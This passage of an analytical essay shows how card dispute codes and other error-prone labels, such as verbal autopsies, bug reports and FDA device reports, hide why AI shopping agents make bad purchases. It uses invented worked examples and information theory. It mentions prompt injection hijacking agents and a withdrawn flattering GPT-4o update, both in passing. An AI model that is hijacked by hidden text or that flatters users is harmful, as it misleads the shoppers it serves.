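Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Calibration*, describe software that applies the model to verbal autopsies. In countries where full autopsies are scarce, interviewers ask relatives about the symptoms of someone who has died, and an algorithm assigns a cause of death. The algorithm often chooses the wrong one. The model relates the labels to the true causes like this:

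share with label j = sum over all causes i of (true share of cause i × chance that cause i receives label j)

A misclassification matrix gives the probability that each cause leads to each label, with a row for each cause and a column for each label. The same arithmetic works for card disputes, even though reason codes aren't meant to identify the cause, because the model requires only the probability that each cause leads to each code.

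### A thousand invented disputes

In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 disputes over agents' purchases and gives each one either a fraud code or a consumer code. An investigator with full access would trace each dispute to one of four causes: the agent misread the instruction, the shop's listing contained wrong data, hidden text hijacked the agent (prompt injection), or the agent did its job and the shopper regretted the purchase.

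| Cause | Disputes | Chance of a fraud code | Fraud codes | Consumer codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| Bad listing data | 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 |
| Prompt injection | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Regret | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 440 | 560 |

Each cause can lead to disputes with different codes, because the code depends on what the shopper tells the bank. The bank's statistics would contain only the totals, 440 and 560.

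### Working backwards from the totals

If bad listings and prompt injections were the only causes, and the bank knew how often each led to a fraud code, it could easily work out how many disputes each had caused. With a 20% chance of a fraud code for a bad listing and 80% for an injection, the bank would expect 200 fraud codes if bad listings caused all 1,000 disputes. Each injection in place of a bad listing adds 0.6 to that number. A total of 440 is 240 above 200, so the bank would infer 240 ÷ 0.6 = 400 injections and 600 bad listings.

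With four causes, the same total says much less. If every cause had a 50% chance of a fraud code, the bank would expect 500. Each bad listing lowers that number by 0.3, and each injection raises it by 0.3. The actual total is 60 below 500, so bad listings must outnumber injections by 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. That is all the bank can work out, even if it knows every chance in the table. These four mixtures of causes all fit:

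| Misread instruction | Bad listing data | Prompt injection | Regret | Fraud codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 440 |
| 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 440 |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 440 |
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 440 |

In the second row, the agent has a serious problem with instructions. In the third it has done nothing wrong, and in the fourth it needs urgent protection from attackers. Collecting more disputes would not show which row is correct. A million disputes would give a precise fraud share of 44%, but misread instructions could still account for anywhere from none to 80% of them. Pramanik and colleagues warn similarly that in verbal autopsies, a large number of records makes the estimates look precise without removing the errors in the labels.

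Extra codes help only if the causes differ in how often they receive them. Suppose the bank introduced ten codes, but shoppers with a misread instruction and shoppers with regrets both said "I didn't want this", and the two groups received each code at the same rate. The bank could then recover at most their combined total of 600. A mixture of causes can also produce the same codes as a single cause. In the example, 50% is halfway between 20% and 80%, so 100 misread instructions produce the same codes, on average, as 50 bad listings and 50 injections. To recover the count for every cause, the bank needs at least as many codes as causes, and no cause's row of chances can be a weighted combination of the other rows.

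Causes that are coded almost alike can be separated in theory, but the resulting estimates are unstable. If the two causes in the earlier example had 47% and 53% chances of receiving a fraud code, random variation could easily add 15 fraud codes, which would raise the estimated number of injections by 15 ÷ 0.06 = 250. With chances of 20% and 80%, the same 15 codes would raise it by only 25. The software that Pramanik and colleagues describe therefore leaves a label uncorrected by default if its chances vary by less than 10 percentage points across the causes.

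### Where the table of chances comes from

The bank example assumes that the chances are known, but in practice someone has to measure them on cases where the true cause is known. Researchers did this for verbal autopsies using child deaths in seven countries. For each death, they had both an interview with the family and a much better diagnosis, which a panel of experts made using tissue samples and laboratory tests.

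Such cases are scarce. According to *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, 75% of the cells in the country tables had six or fewer cases, and 32% had none. The researchers could not simply pool the countries because the error rates differed significantly between them.

With so few cases, one option is to assume that the errors follow a simple pattern. In the simplest version of the model, the algorithm either identifies the true cause from distinctive symptoms or defaults to causes it is biased towards, whatever the child died of. For nine causes of death, this reduces the number of probabilities to estimate from 72 to 17. The assumption might also hold for bank staff, if they resemble the doctors Bowker and Star described, who had favourite codes.

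The corrections can be large and can go in either direction. In one set of newborn deaths from India, the correction reduced the number attributed to pneumonia from 38 to 16, while in a set from Ethiopia it raised the number from 34 to 53. Doctors had assigned the causes of death from interviews in India, and an algorithm had done so in Ethiopia, so using a table from one system to correct figures from another could make them less accurate.

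A table for card disputes might also go out of date quickly. If shoppers learned that "I never approved this" works better than "it doesn't fit", the chance that a misread instruction gets a fraud code might rise from 50% to 60%. The example would then have 480 fraud codes instead of 440, although the agents had made the same mistakes.

### Measuring the information in bits

Information theory offers a way to put a number on how much the code reveals. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of four equally likely causes takes two bits, because two such questions are enough. It takes slightly less here, since some causes are more common than others and a guess is more likely to be right. The formula multiplies each cause's share by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share, and adds up the results:

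0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2)
= 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.332 + 0.464
= 1.85 bits

The next step is to repeat the calculation for the disputes that received each code. Of the 440 with a fraud code, 200 came from misread instructions, 60 from bad listings, 80 from injections and 100 from regret. Those shares give 1.84 bits, so someone who sees a fraud code is almost as uncertain about the cause as before. The 560 disputes with a consumer code give 1.67 bits. The average uncertainty that remains is

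0.44 × 1.84 + 0.56 × 1.67 = 1.75 bits

The code therefore provides 1.85 − 1.75 = 0.10 bits of information, about 5% of the 1.85 bits needed to identify the cause. An analyst who always guessed "misread instruction" would be right 400 times in 1,000. With the codes, the analyst would do best to guess "misread instruction" for fraud codes and "bad listing" for consumer codes, and would be right 440 times.

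Having only two codes is part of the problem, since they can supply at most one bit, but inconsistent coding does more damage. If the bank always used one code for misread instructions and injections, and the other for bad listings and regret, each code would cover 500 disputes and the choice of code would supply a full bit, ten times as much. Visa's 25 codes could in principle carry up to 4.6 bits, but they would reveal little about an agent's mistakes if disputes about the same problem ended up under different codes.

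A dispute code that gives little information about the cause on average can still help investigators find cases with a particular cause. In the example, prompt injection causes 10% of all disputes, 18% of those with a fraud code, and less than 4% of those with a consumer code. A security team looking for prompt injection with time to read 50 files should start with those that have a fraud code.

### An improvement that barely shows

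Suppose the model developer halves the number of misread instructions, from 400 to 200, and nothing else changes. That leaves 800 disputes, of which 340 (100 + 60 + 80 + 100) have a fraud code. The fraud share falls from 44% to 42.5%.

Few people would notice this fall in the share. With about 1,000 disputes a month, chance alone typically moves the share by about 1.6 percentage points. The share would also have fallen to 42.5% if the developer had done nothing and shops had made 67 more listing errors. A manager could reasonably take that number as a sign that the repair had failed.

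The total number of disputes is more informative here because it falls by a fifth, but it also depends on how many people use the agent. If orders grew by 25% over the same period, the bank would again have 1,000 disputes, 425 of them with a fraud code. The developer would need the number of orders to see that the agent had improved, and even then the codes would not show which cause had become rarer.

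### Bug reports that were not about bugs

The chances in the example are guesses, but researchers in other fields have measured how often labels are wrong, usually by rereading the files. For *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller reread 7,401 issue reports from five open-source software projects. Developers had already fixed all the reported problems, so the researchers could see what each repair involved.

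Herzig read every report and its comments, checked the code change if the problem was still unclear, and assigned a type using fixed rules. A second reader, Just, rechecked the 3,093 reports that seemed to have the wrong type, without knowing which type Herzig had chosen. They disagreed about 340 and settled those together. The work took 725 hours.

About two in five reports had the wrong type. Of those filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as a request for an improvement or a mistake in the documentation. Only 2.8% of the reports filed as feature requests turned out to be bugs. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody rechecked the reports that Herzig considered correct. The rate also depends on how the types are defined. For example, Herzig and colleagues counted a request to reword an error message as an improvement, but other people might call that a bug.

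The errors affected research that relied on the labels. Software researchers often count the bug reports linked to each file of code to find the most error-prone files. On average, 39% of the files linked to at least one supposed bug had never had a bug. Depending on the project, 16% to 40% of the files ranked in the worst 10% did not belong there. A team that used the ranking to decide which code to inspect would have spent some time on files that had only received new features. More than 150 published studies, including several by Zeller, had cited the standard methods for linking reports to code, and the errors cast doubt on any that relied on unchecked labels.

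Herzig and colleagues suspect the main reason is that the person who reports a problem picks its type, often before anyone understands the problem. Many systems also select "bug" by default. The developer who later finds the cause could correct the type but has little reason to, since the problem is already solved. Similarly, a platform that fixes its agent after a complaint filed under "billing" could leave that label uncorrected.

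The number of available types also mattered. Two of the projects used the Bugzilla tracker. The other three used Jira, which by default offered more types. People using Bugzilla who had neither a bug nor a feature request to report had to choose one of them anyway. In the Bugzilla projects, 57% and 60% of the issues labeled as feature requests were something else, compared with at most 9% in the Jira projects.

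### Deaths filed under other categories

A wrong label can do more harm if people use labels to decide which reports to read. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They classify each event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) searched for deaths among the reports that were not classified as deaths.

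The researchers' software searched the database for words that suggested a death or serious injury, and found 290,141 reports from December 1991 to April 2020. Reporters had classified 52% of these as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the other reports and found that 23% described a patient who had died. They estimated that 31,552 reports of deaths were in other categories, or 17% of all the reports of deaths that the search had found.

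According to the study, this could delay the discovery of dangerous devices, because the FDA routinely reviewed every report classified as a death but not every report of an injury or malfunction. An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the agency reviews all reports, which would have meant reviewing about 150,000 a month at the time.

The FDA also disputes what counts as an error. Its web page *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report may mention a death and still belong in another category, unless the reporter thinks the device was or may have been a factor. Some of the 31,552 reports may therefore be in the correct category. But the rules also require a report of death when the cause of death is unknown, and over 95% of the reports came from manufacturers, who have an interest in whether the device is blamed.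 The study could measure how often the category and the description disagreed about whether the patient died, but not how often a device was to blame.

For devices that use AI, the categories reveal even less. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about such devices from 2010 to 2023. Reporters had classified 91% as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Because nearly every report has the same label, knowing whether a report was classified as a malfunction gives less than half a bit of information about the cause or anything else.

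Many of the supposed malfunctions were user errors. One person, for example, had tested their blood sugar with expired strips. In a case classified as an injury, a heart analysis had missed a patient's disease, and the company found that its analyst, not its software, had made the mistake. The only two reports classified as deaths described deaths with no apparent connection to the device. Lalani and colleagues found the opposite error, so a correction based on their figures would have made these classifications less accurate.

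Babic and colleagues also describe a fault that no individual report could reveal. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is unreliable, but none of the 70 healthy patients can tell from their own result, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. It would be just as hard to tell from one shopper's complaint that an agent chooses a poor product slightly too often.

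### Causes of death that explain little

The problem with death certificates is closer to the one with the fraud code. The official cause of death should be the disease or injury that started the chain of events, but doctors often write down a later step, such as sepsis or heart failure, or something vague. Epidemiologists call these entries "garbage codes". An entry of "sepsis" can be true without showing whether malaria, diabetes or a road accident led to it.

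*Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) sorts these codes into four classes by how vague they are. "Sepsis" is in the vaguest class because the cause could be an infection, a chronic disease or an injury. "Unspecified stroke" is in the most specific class because it leaves only three possible kinds of stroke. In 2015, the two vaguest classes accounted for between 3.7% and 67.3% of registered deaths, depending on the place.

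The Global Burden of Disease study reassigns such deaths to more likely causes. Together with some other corrections, this moved ischemic stroke from 28th to 5th among causes of death in the United States in 2015, and opioid use disorders from 141st to 16th. An official who set priorities from the uncorrected list would have had little reason to worry about opioids.

The corrected rankings are also estimates, and some depend on strong assumptions. The study divides about 40% of the deaths with garbage codes among the possible causes in the same proportions as the deaths with a specific code. Suppose doctors record 60 deaths from disease A, 40 from disease B and 100 as unspecified. The method would assign 60 of the unspecified deaths to A and 40 to B, for totals of 120 and 80. But if B is harder to diagnose, the true totals might be 80 and 120, and the method would wrongly rank A first. Johnson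 and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and hope to replace it by linking death certificates to hospital records.

Death certificates for drug overdoses often fail to name the drug. Ruhm (2016), in *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, estimated how many would have mentioned opioid painkillers if every certificate had named at least one drug. For 2012, this adjustment raised the share from 38.6% to 54.3%. A later review, *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose*, reports that the size of such corrections varies widely between states, because some omit the drug much more often than others. A state that usually names the drug can therefore appear to have a worse opioid problem than one that often omits it. Similarly, an agent platform that labels its failures honestly could appear to have a worse record than one that doesn't.

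Vague codes can also hide a new cause. *Measuring misclassification of Covid-19 as garbage codes* examined 1,365 hospital deaths in three Brazilian state capitals that had been attributed to causes such as unspecified pneumonia, sepsis or respiratory failure. Doctors reread the medical files and found COVID-19 in 17.3% of the patients under 60 and 25.5% of the older ones. Applying these proportions to the whole country would add 37,163 deaths to the COVID-19 total. That figure assumes that hospitals elsewhere made similar errors, but the rereading is stronger evidence than a statistical adjustment. Deaths under these codes had also risen substantially in 2020, which suggested a problem even before anyone reviewed the files.

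### No such check for agent disputes

No published study appears to have checked the codes on disputes over agents' purchases in this way, so it is unknown whether a misread instruction leads to a fraud code half the time, as in the example, or nearly always. The error rates for bug reports and death certificates can't be used to estimate this, because they vary widely even between similar projects and neighbouring states.

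The closest equivalent is probably the registry of agent incidents by Kumar and colleagues, who tested how much their doubtful labels mattered. Of the 380 records in which they thought an agent had acted, 33% involved real harm. They then relabeled every record in which the agent's role was debatable, once to make that share as low as possible and once to make it as high as possible, and got 27% and 42%. This shows how much doubt about the agent's role could change the figure, but not how many of the labels are wrong.

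An audit of card disputes would also be harder than the studies of bugs and deaths, because a bank's dispute file usually contains neither the shopper's instruction nor the agent's log. Herzig and colleagues could look at the code change that solved each problem, and the Brazilian doctors had medical files. Someone could reread all 1,000 dispute files in the example and still not know which 400 agents had misread their instructions.

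## What reaches developers and how late

The company that runs the agent usually has the instructions and logs missing from a bank's dispute file, but it may never hear about the dispute. A complaint about a bad purchase goes to the shopper's bank, the merchant's bank and the merchant before it reaches anyone who could fix the agent, and none of these companies needs to know why the agent erred.

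### From the shopper to the model developer

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for US Pro subscribers, which lets its agents pay with a user's card. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the shopper reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID. Each approval creates a record of what the shopper allowed the agent to buy.

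Suppose a shopper approves a water filter without noticing that the agent has dropped the last letter of the model number. A week later the filter arrives and doesn't fit. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what their agents buy and require them to "promptly raise any errors with the relevant financial institution or payment provider". The shopper can presumably complain to OpenAI as well, but the bank is the one that can reverse the charge. OpenAI has the conversation in which the agent dropped the letter.

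The table shows where the complaint goes next. The last column distinguishes what the companies' terms and procedures establish from what is only a reasonable inference.

| Step | What the sender passes on | What holds back the rest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper to issuer | "It doesn't fit" | The dispute file has no field for the instruction, and the shopper wants a refund more than a repair | Missing field documented, motive inferred |
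| Issuer to acquirer | Reason code, amount and evidence | The agent platform has no role in the procedure | Documented |
| Acquirer to merchant | The dispute and a deadline for contesting it | The merchant needs only the evidence that fits the code | Documented |
| Merchant to agent platform | At most, news of a refund or chargeback | Explaining the reason takes staff time and earns the merchant nothing | Status update documented, motive inferred |
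| Agent platform to model developer | Whatever the platform chooses to report | Limits on the use of customers' data, and the option of switching to another model | Data limits documented, motive inferred |

The merchant handles returns because it is the merchant of record, the company that sells the goods and appears on the card statement. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, a guide for shops that connect their checkouts to ChatGPT, states that the merchant is responsible for refunds and chargebacks. Sellers also remain the merchant of record under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for such connections, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google uses. This suits the shopper because the merchant has the money and can take back the filter. It also means the merchant has the best record of why the shopper returned it.

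Some information returns to the platform. In its guide, OpenAI asks shops to send ChatGPT an automatic message when the status of a refund or chargeback changes, and Stripe, the payment company, lists refunds among the updates that the Agentic Commerce Protocol can carry. The guide's stated purpose is to keep the shop's and OpenAI's records of the order consistent. For that, the shop only has to report that the money went back, not that the bank used code 13.3 or that the filter was the wrong model. OpenAI could still use the message to find a conversation worth reading, though its engineers may not do so.

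A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet may not produce such a message. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the Wallet as a way to pay that businesses can accept with their existing systems. A shop can therefore treat the order much like any other card payment, without connecting its order records to ChatGPT, but then it probably has no automatic way to tell OpenAI about a refund. This convenience makes shops more likely to accept the Wallet, but OpenAI may lose its best evidence of bad purchases as a result.

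OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, so it also loses no commission when the filter is returned. A platform that earned commissions would probably have to learn about refunds to repay its share. But commissions would also create a hidden conflict of interest, as Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

OpenAI is both the platform and the model developer here, so the last step happens inside one company. A start-up that builds a shopping agent on OpenAI's model has to decide what to report. OpenAI's services agreement lets it use business customers' content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not, by default, to develop or improve its services. OpenAI could therefore process thousands of misread instructions that its engineers are not free to learn from.

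The start-up can still send OpenAI a bug report with a few examples, but it may have little reason to if it can solve the problem faster by rewriting the agent's standing instructions or switching to a competitor's model. Either fix would help its own customers but leave other platforms with the same fault.

### Months of disputes, weeks between models

Card network rules commonly give cardholders about 120 days to dispute a purchase, and the period can start later if the goods or services come later. The traveller who books a flight in January for July might be able to complain until November. For a billing error on a credit card, Regulation Z then gives the bank up to two complete billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve it. Liability insurance is slower, because the insurer has a closed claim to analyse only after the gym discovers that its database is gone, demands compensation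 and reaches a settlement, which can easily take a year or more.

Some developers now release new models every few weeks. At one release every six weeks, a dispute that ends five months after the purchase concerns a model about three releases old, and an insurance claim that closes after 18 months concerns one 13 releases old. Trout and colleagues argue that insurance pricing based on past claims will always lag behind agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents could complete tasks about 23 times as long when the 18-month claim closed as when the loss happened.

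Old complaints can still be useful because a bug in the software that connects the model to a shop may survive several changes of model, and a new model may have the same weakness as the one before. To check whether a fault remains, the developer needs to know which version made the purchase, but neither a reason code nor a typical liability claim records that.

The delay can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 orders a month and normally gets 1% of them wrong. A faulty model raises the error rate to 4% in March, and the developer replaces the model on 1 April. Every shopper with a wrong order complains, and complaints about each month's orders arrive evenly over the next three months.

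| Month | Wrong orders | Complaints received |
|---|---|---|
| March | 400 | 100 |
| April | 100 | 200 |
| May | 100 | 200 |
| June | 100 | 200 |
| July | 100 | 100 |

Complaints double just after the repair and stay high for three months. Someone who saw only the totals might blame the new model and bring back the old one. Sorting the complaints by order date would show which model placed the orders. Banks and merchants have that date, but a platform that receives only a monthly count does not.

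The evidence may also be gone by the time a complaint arrives. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that investigators cannot reconstruct an incident purely in retrospect. A platform therefore has to save logs of ordinary purchases before it knows which purchases went wrong. This costs money and creates a privacy risk, since most of the logs will cover purchases that nobody questions.

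### Repairs that follow the label

A dispute category can lead to the right repair, as in Wagman's example of chip cards. The card industry made whichever party had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave companies a strong reason to upgrade. The category worked well because "counterfeit" described the cause of the loss, and the party that paid could install the remedy. When an agent makes a purchase, often the category does not describe the cause of the loss and the party that pays cannot install the remedy.

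The next table applies four labels to the filter with the missing letter.

| Label | Repair it suggests | Would it solve the problem? | Evidence that companies respond this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Check the buyer's identity more strictly, or block agents | Only if the shopper notices the error while approving, or if no agent can order | Companies do both, but the link to dispute codes is inferred |
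| Not as described | Improve the product listing | Probably not, since the listing was accurate | Inferred |
| User error | Warn shoppers to check model numbers | Sometimes | Inferred |
| Model behaviour | Correct how the agent copies model numbers | Yes | OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, though not because of disputes |

Card disputes have no label for model behaviour, so a merchant or bank acting on its own figures will tend to choose one of the other repairs.

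Blocking agents is already common. Constantin reports that United Airlines has said it will stop them from booking tickets and that Amazon does not let them buy on its platform. OpenAI has warned that fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases by agents. In *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its guidance for businesses, asks websites to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from automated software. This would let a shop tell a ChatGPT agent from an unknown bot.

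Neither article connects the blocks to dispute codes, and companies may have other reasons for them, such as wanting customers to visit their own websites. But Visa's monitoring gives a shop a plausible motive. If agent orders pushed its dispute ratio towards the limit, refusing those orders would be the quickest way to lower it. The shop would sell fewer wrong filters, but the agent would still drop letters when ordering from other shops.

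Stricter checks could make fraud codes rarer even if the agent made just as many mistakes. A shopper who used Face ID to approve buying a filter can hardly tell the bank "I never approved this purchase", so more shoppers would say that the filter doesn't fit, or return it. OpenAI expects users eventually to set limits and leave individual purchases to the agent, and fraud codes might then become more common again. Wagman, who founded an AI company, thinks approval of every purchase won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button".

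A better listing might help a little. Merchants can send product information directly to OpenAI (2026) under terms it published in June, so a shop could list the refrigerators each filter fits. A careful agent might then detect the mismatch. But if the same fault affected 300 shops, each would have to add the information separately, while the platform could fix the agent once.

A warning to users is the cheapest of these repairs, and it fits OpenAI's terms, which require users to give agents "appropriate purchase guidance". The warning is fair if shoppers can see the model number and have a reason to check it, but it doesn't help a shopper who asked for "the filter for my fridge" and relied on the agent to find the number.

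### Developers' own logs

A developer could reasonably say that it doesn't need dispute codes to improve its agent. Its logs are available the same day and contain the shopper's words, the pages the agent read and each action it took. A bank's code arrives months later and may reveal almost nothing about the cause, as the invented disputes showed. Logs can also reveal failures that nobody reported, as *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* showed for coding sessions.

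The objection is largely right about the codes. Any engineer would rather read the conversation about the filter than learn that the bank had chosen code 13.3. Logs are also better than complaints at revealing problems users never notice, such as an agent ignoring a cheaper offer.

However, a log normally ends before the result is known. The shopper asks for a filter, the agent finds one, the shopper approves it and the payment goes through. If the instruction included the full model number, a reviewer could spot the missing letter. Otherwise the conversation looks like a success, and the only sign of trouble is a parcel that comes back ten days later. The ticket with the one-hour connection would look fine too. But in a coding session, the user often sees the broken program at once and complains to the agent, so the log records the failure.

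The developer therefore needs to know the outcome of an order more than the reason code, and even a very simple record of outcomes could be valuable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent places a million orders and 1%, or 10,000, are wrong. Shoppers return 50,000 orders for various reasons, and 6,000 of those are wrong orders. A team with time to read 1,000 logs would find about 10 wrong orders by sampling randomly from all the orders, and about 120 by sampling randomly from the returns. This method would work without a reason code or any information about AI in the dispute. The merchant would only need to tell the platform which orders came back.

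Testing before release cannot fully replace this information. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, data and other agents while they work, so the conditions that lead to an incident may never have existed during development or testing. They also warn that people and agents can leave different accounts of the same event. For example, the log may correctly record that the shopper approved the order, while the shopper correctly remembers asking for something else.

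A company's logs also cover only its own agents. In one of Wagman's examples, an agent planning a user's family vacation accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user's platform can see the offer, but only the airline can see why its agent made it. Similarly, if hidden text on a web page hijacks shopping agents from four companies, each company may find a handful of odd purchases in its logs and treat them as unrelated mistakes.

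### Reports shared between airlines

Aviation had this problem before it set up a shared reporting system. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

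NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent it more than two million confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. Expert analysts read the reports and can call the people who wrote them for details before removing the identifying information. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway, NASA can alert whoever can correct it.

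The FAA generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, although this does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's lack of power to punish pilots also encourages them to report. Nobody can say how many crashes the reporting system has prevented, but it is valuable because its descriptions can reach other airlines before a near miss becomes a crash.

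An agent platform has no comparable reward for describing its failures to competitors. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier, which might help. Pilots also usually know what they were trying to do and what confused them, whereas a shopper with the wrong filter doesn't know what the agent read or where the letter disappeared. The most useful reports would therefore have to come from the platform's engineers.

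### What anesthesiologists learned from old claims

Trout and colleagues also cite the Closed Claims Project as evidence that insurance data can improve safety. The American Society of Anesthesiologists started the project in the mid-1980s, when its members faced high insurance premiums. Practising anesthesiologists reviewed insurers' files on finished malpractice claims and recorded on a standard form what had happened to each patient and how. They did not rely on the legal category of the claim, which would usually have been some form of negligence.

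The project could find patterns that a single hospital was unlikely to notice. In 1988, Caplan, Ward and colleagues described 14 healthy patients whose hearts had unexpectedly stopped during spinal anesthesia. In *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (1990), Caplan, Posner and colleagues examined 1,541 claims, 522 of which involved breathing problems. They judged that better monitoring, such as devices that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in their breath, could have prevented 72% of these injuries.

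Even with the full files, the reviewers could not always find a cause. The largest group of breathing problems, with 196 cases, was "inadequate ventilation", which they used when a patient had clearly not breathed enough but the file did not show exactly why. This residual category was still more useful than "negligence" because it suggested a remedy. A monitor can warn the doctor that a patient isn't breathing properly, whatever the reason. Separating Replit's development and production databases was a similar remedy, since it didn't depend on knowing exactly why the failure happened.

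Trout and colleagues write that the project's lessons "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities". The project's own data leave some doubt about how much of the improvement came from the new monitors. Cheney, Posner and colleagues (2006) studied 6,894 claims for injuries between 1975 and 2000 and found that the share involving death or permanent brain damage fell steadily. The fall began before the monitors came into wide use in 1986 and did not noticeably speed up afterwards. Training, drugs and equipment were also improving. A falling share of claims also doesn't necessarily mean that the risk to patients fell.

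The project is therefore stronger evidence that experts can find causes in old claims than that claims data alone made anesthesia safer. It also had two advantages that an equivalent for agents would lack. Malpractice claims often take years to close, but a lesson about breathing tubes was still useful by then. A malpractice file also normally contains the patient's medical records, while an insurer's file on the gym's database might contain a repair bill and a lawyer's letter but no log from the agent.

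### When lawyers control the findings

Somebody usually investigates the cause of a large loss, but the findings may not reach the insurer or the model developer, as research on cyberattacks shows. In the United States, a company can often keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, along with material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. So after an attack, the company's lawyers often hire the forensic investigators themselves, hoping this protection, loosely called privilege, will cover the findings.

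For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who respond to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who inside the company could read the conclusions, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. As a result, insurers could pay for an attack without learning in detail how it had happened, and the company's own security staff could miss useful advice.

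The lawyers had reason to be cautious. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the plaintiffs a report by the security firm Mandiant. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant and would probably have wanted a similar report without a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with dozens of employees, several regulators and its accountant. A lawyer could easily conclude that future clients should write down less and share it with fewer people.

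This research covers attacks, so applying it to agents' mistakes is an inference, but companies' incentives look similar in both cases. If the gym sues over its deleted database, the software company's lawyers may not want a document stating that an engineer gave the agent too much access. They might also be reluctant to send the model developer a report on the model's part in the failure, especially if they were considering suing the developer.

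Privilege also has benefits, since engineers may speak more frankly to a lawyer if they do not expect their words to be used in court. It does not normally cover the underlying facts, so the agent's logs do not become privileged just because the company gives them to its lawyer, and the gym could request them in a lawsuit. If the model developer is not part of that lawsuit, it would generally have to ask the software company for the logs, and the company could refuse.

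## Ways to record the cause alongside the claim

Developers will keep struggling to get other companies' logs unless the institutions that handle complaints record more about the agent. Card companies, insurers and technical bodies have started to propose ways to do this. Some proposals would create a category for agent errors, while others would preserve evidence so that someone can work out the cause later.

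### A card category for agent errors

In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which promises to protect cardholders from charges related to "AI agent error". Under this program, the shopper whose agent bought the wrong water filter could report the agent's error as the reason for the dispute. Visa and Mastercard have no dispute code for agent error.

It is unclear whether the protection has started. The announcement said it would apply "in the future". In May, *The next generation of commerce*, American Express' web page about its plans for agents, still used that phrase and promised full terms later. In November, Sean Jackson described American Express as the only credit card company currently offering such protection, in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* But *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei,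 2026), published on 4 December, the day of that rollout, mentioned only the protections that already come with each card.

The preliminary terms on the web page count a purchase as an error if it "deviates from the Card Member-authenticated purchase intent". The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent the company that intent. If the cardholder has first tried to return the item, American Express would cover the full charge and other reasonable costs of the mistake. Claims are subject to review, but the terms don't name the reviewer. American Express would presumably review the claims as well as pay them.

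The table applies this definition to purchases from earlier examples, with some invented details.

| Purchase | Intent the agent sent | Agent error? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter RF-210 | Filter RF-210B | Yes |
| A hundred water bottles | One bottle | Yes |
| Flight with a one-hour connection | Dates, price ceiling, at most one stop | No, because the ticket meets every condition |
| Overpriced charger, after hidden text manipulated the agent | A charger for under $50 | No, if it cost less than $50 |
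| Blazer the shopper dislikes | A "really nice" blazer | Probably not, because the terms warn that subjective wishes may not qualify |

This test is practical because a reviewer can apply it by comparing two records, without finding out why they differ. But a software bug and a model's misreading would both count as agent error, and the manipulated charger, which most needs a security team's attention, might not count at all.

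The test also depends on which record contains the intent. If American Express treated the cart that a shopper approves in ChatGPT Wallet as the intent, the wrong filter would match it. The company's developer tools handle purchase intent and cart details separately, which suggests that "intent" means the earlier instruction, but the preliminary terms don't settle this.

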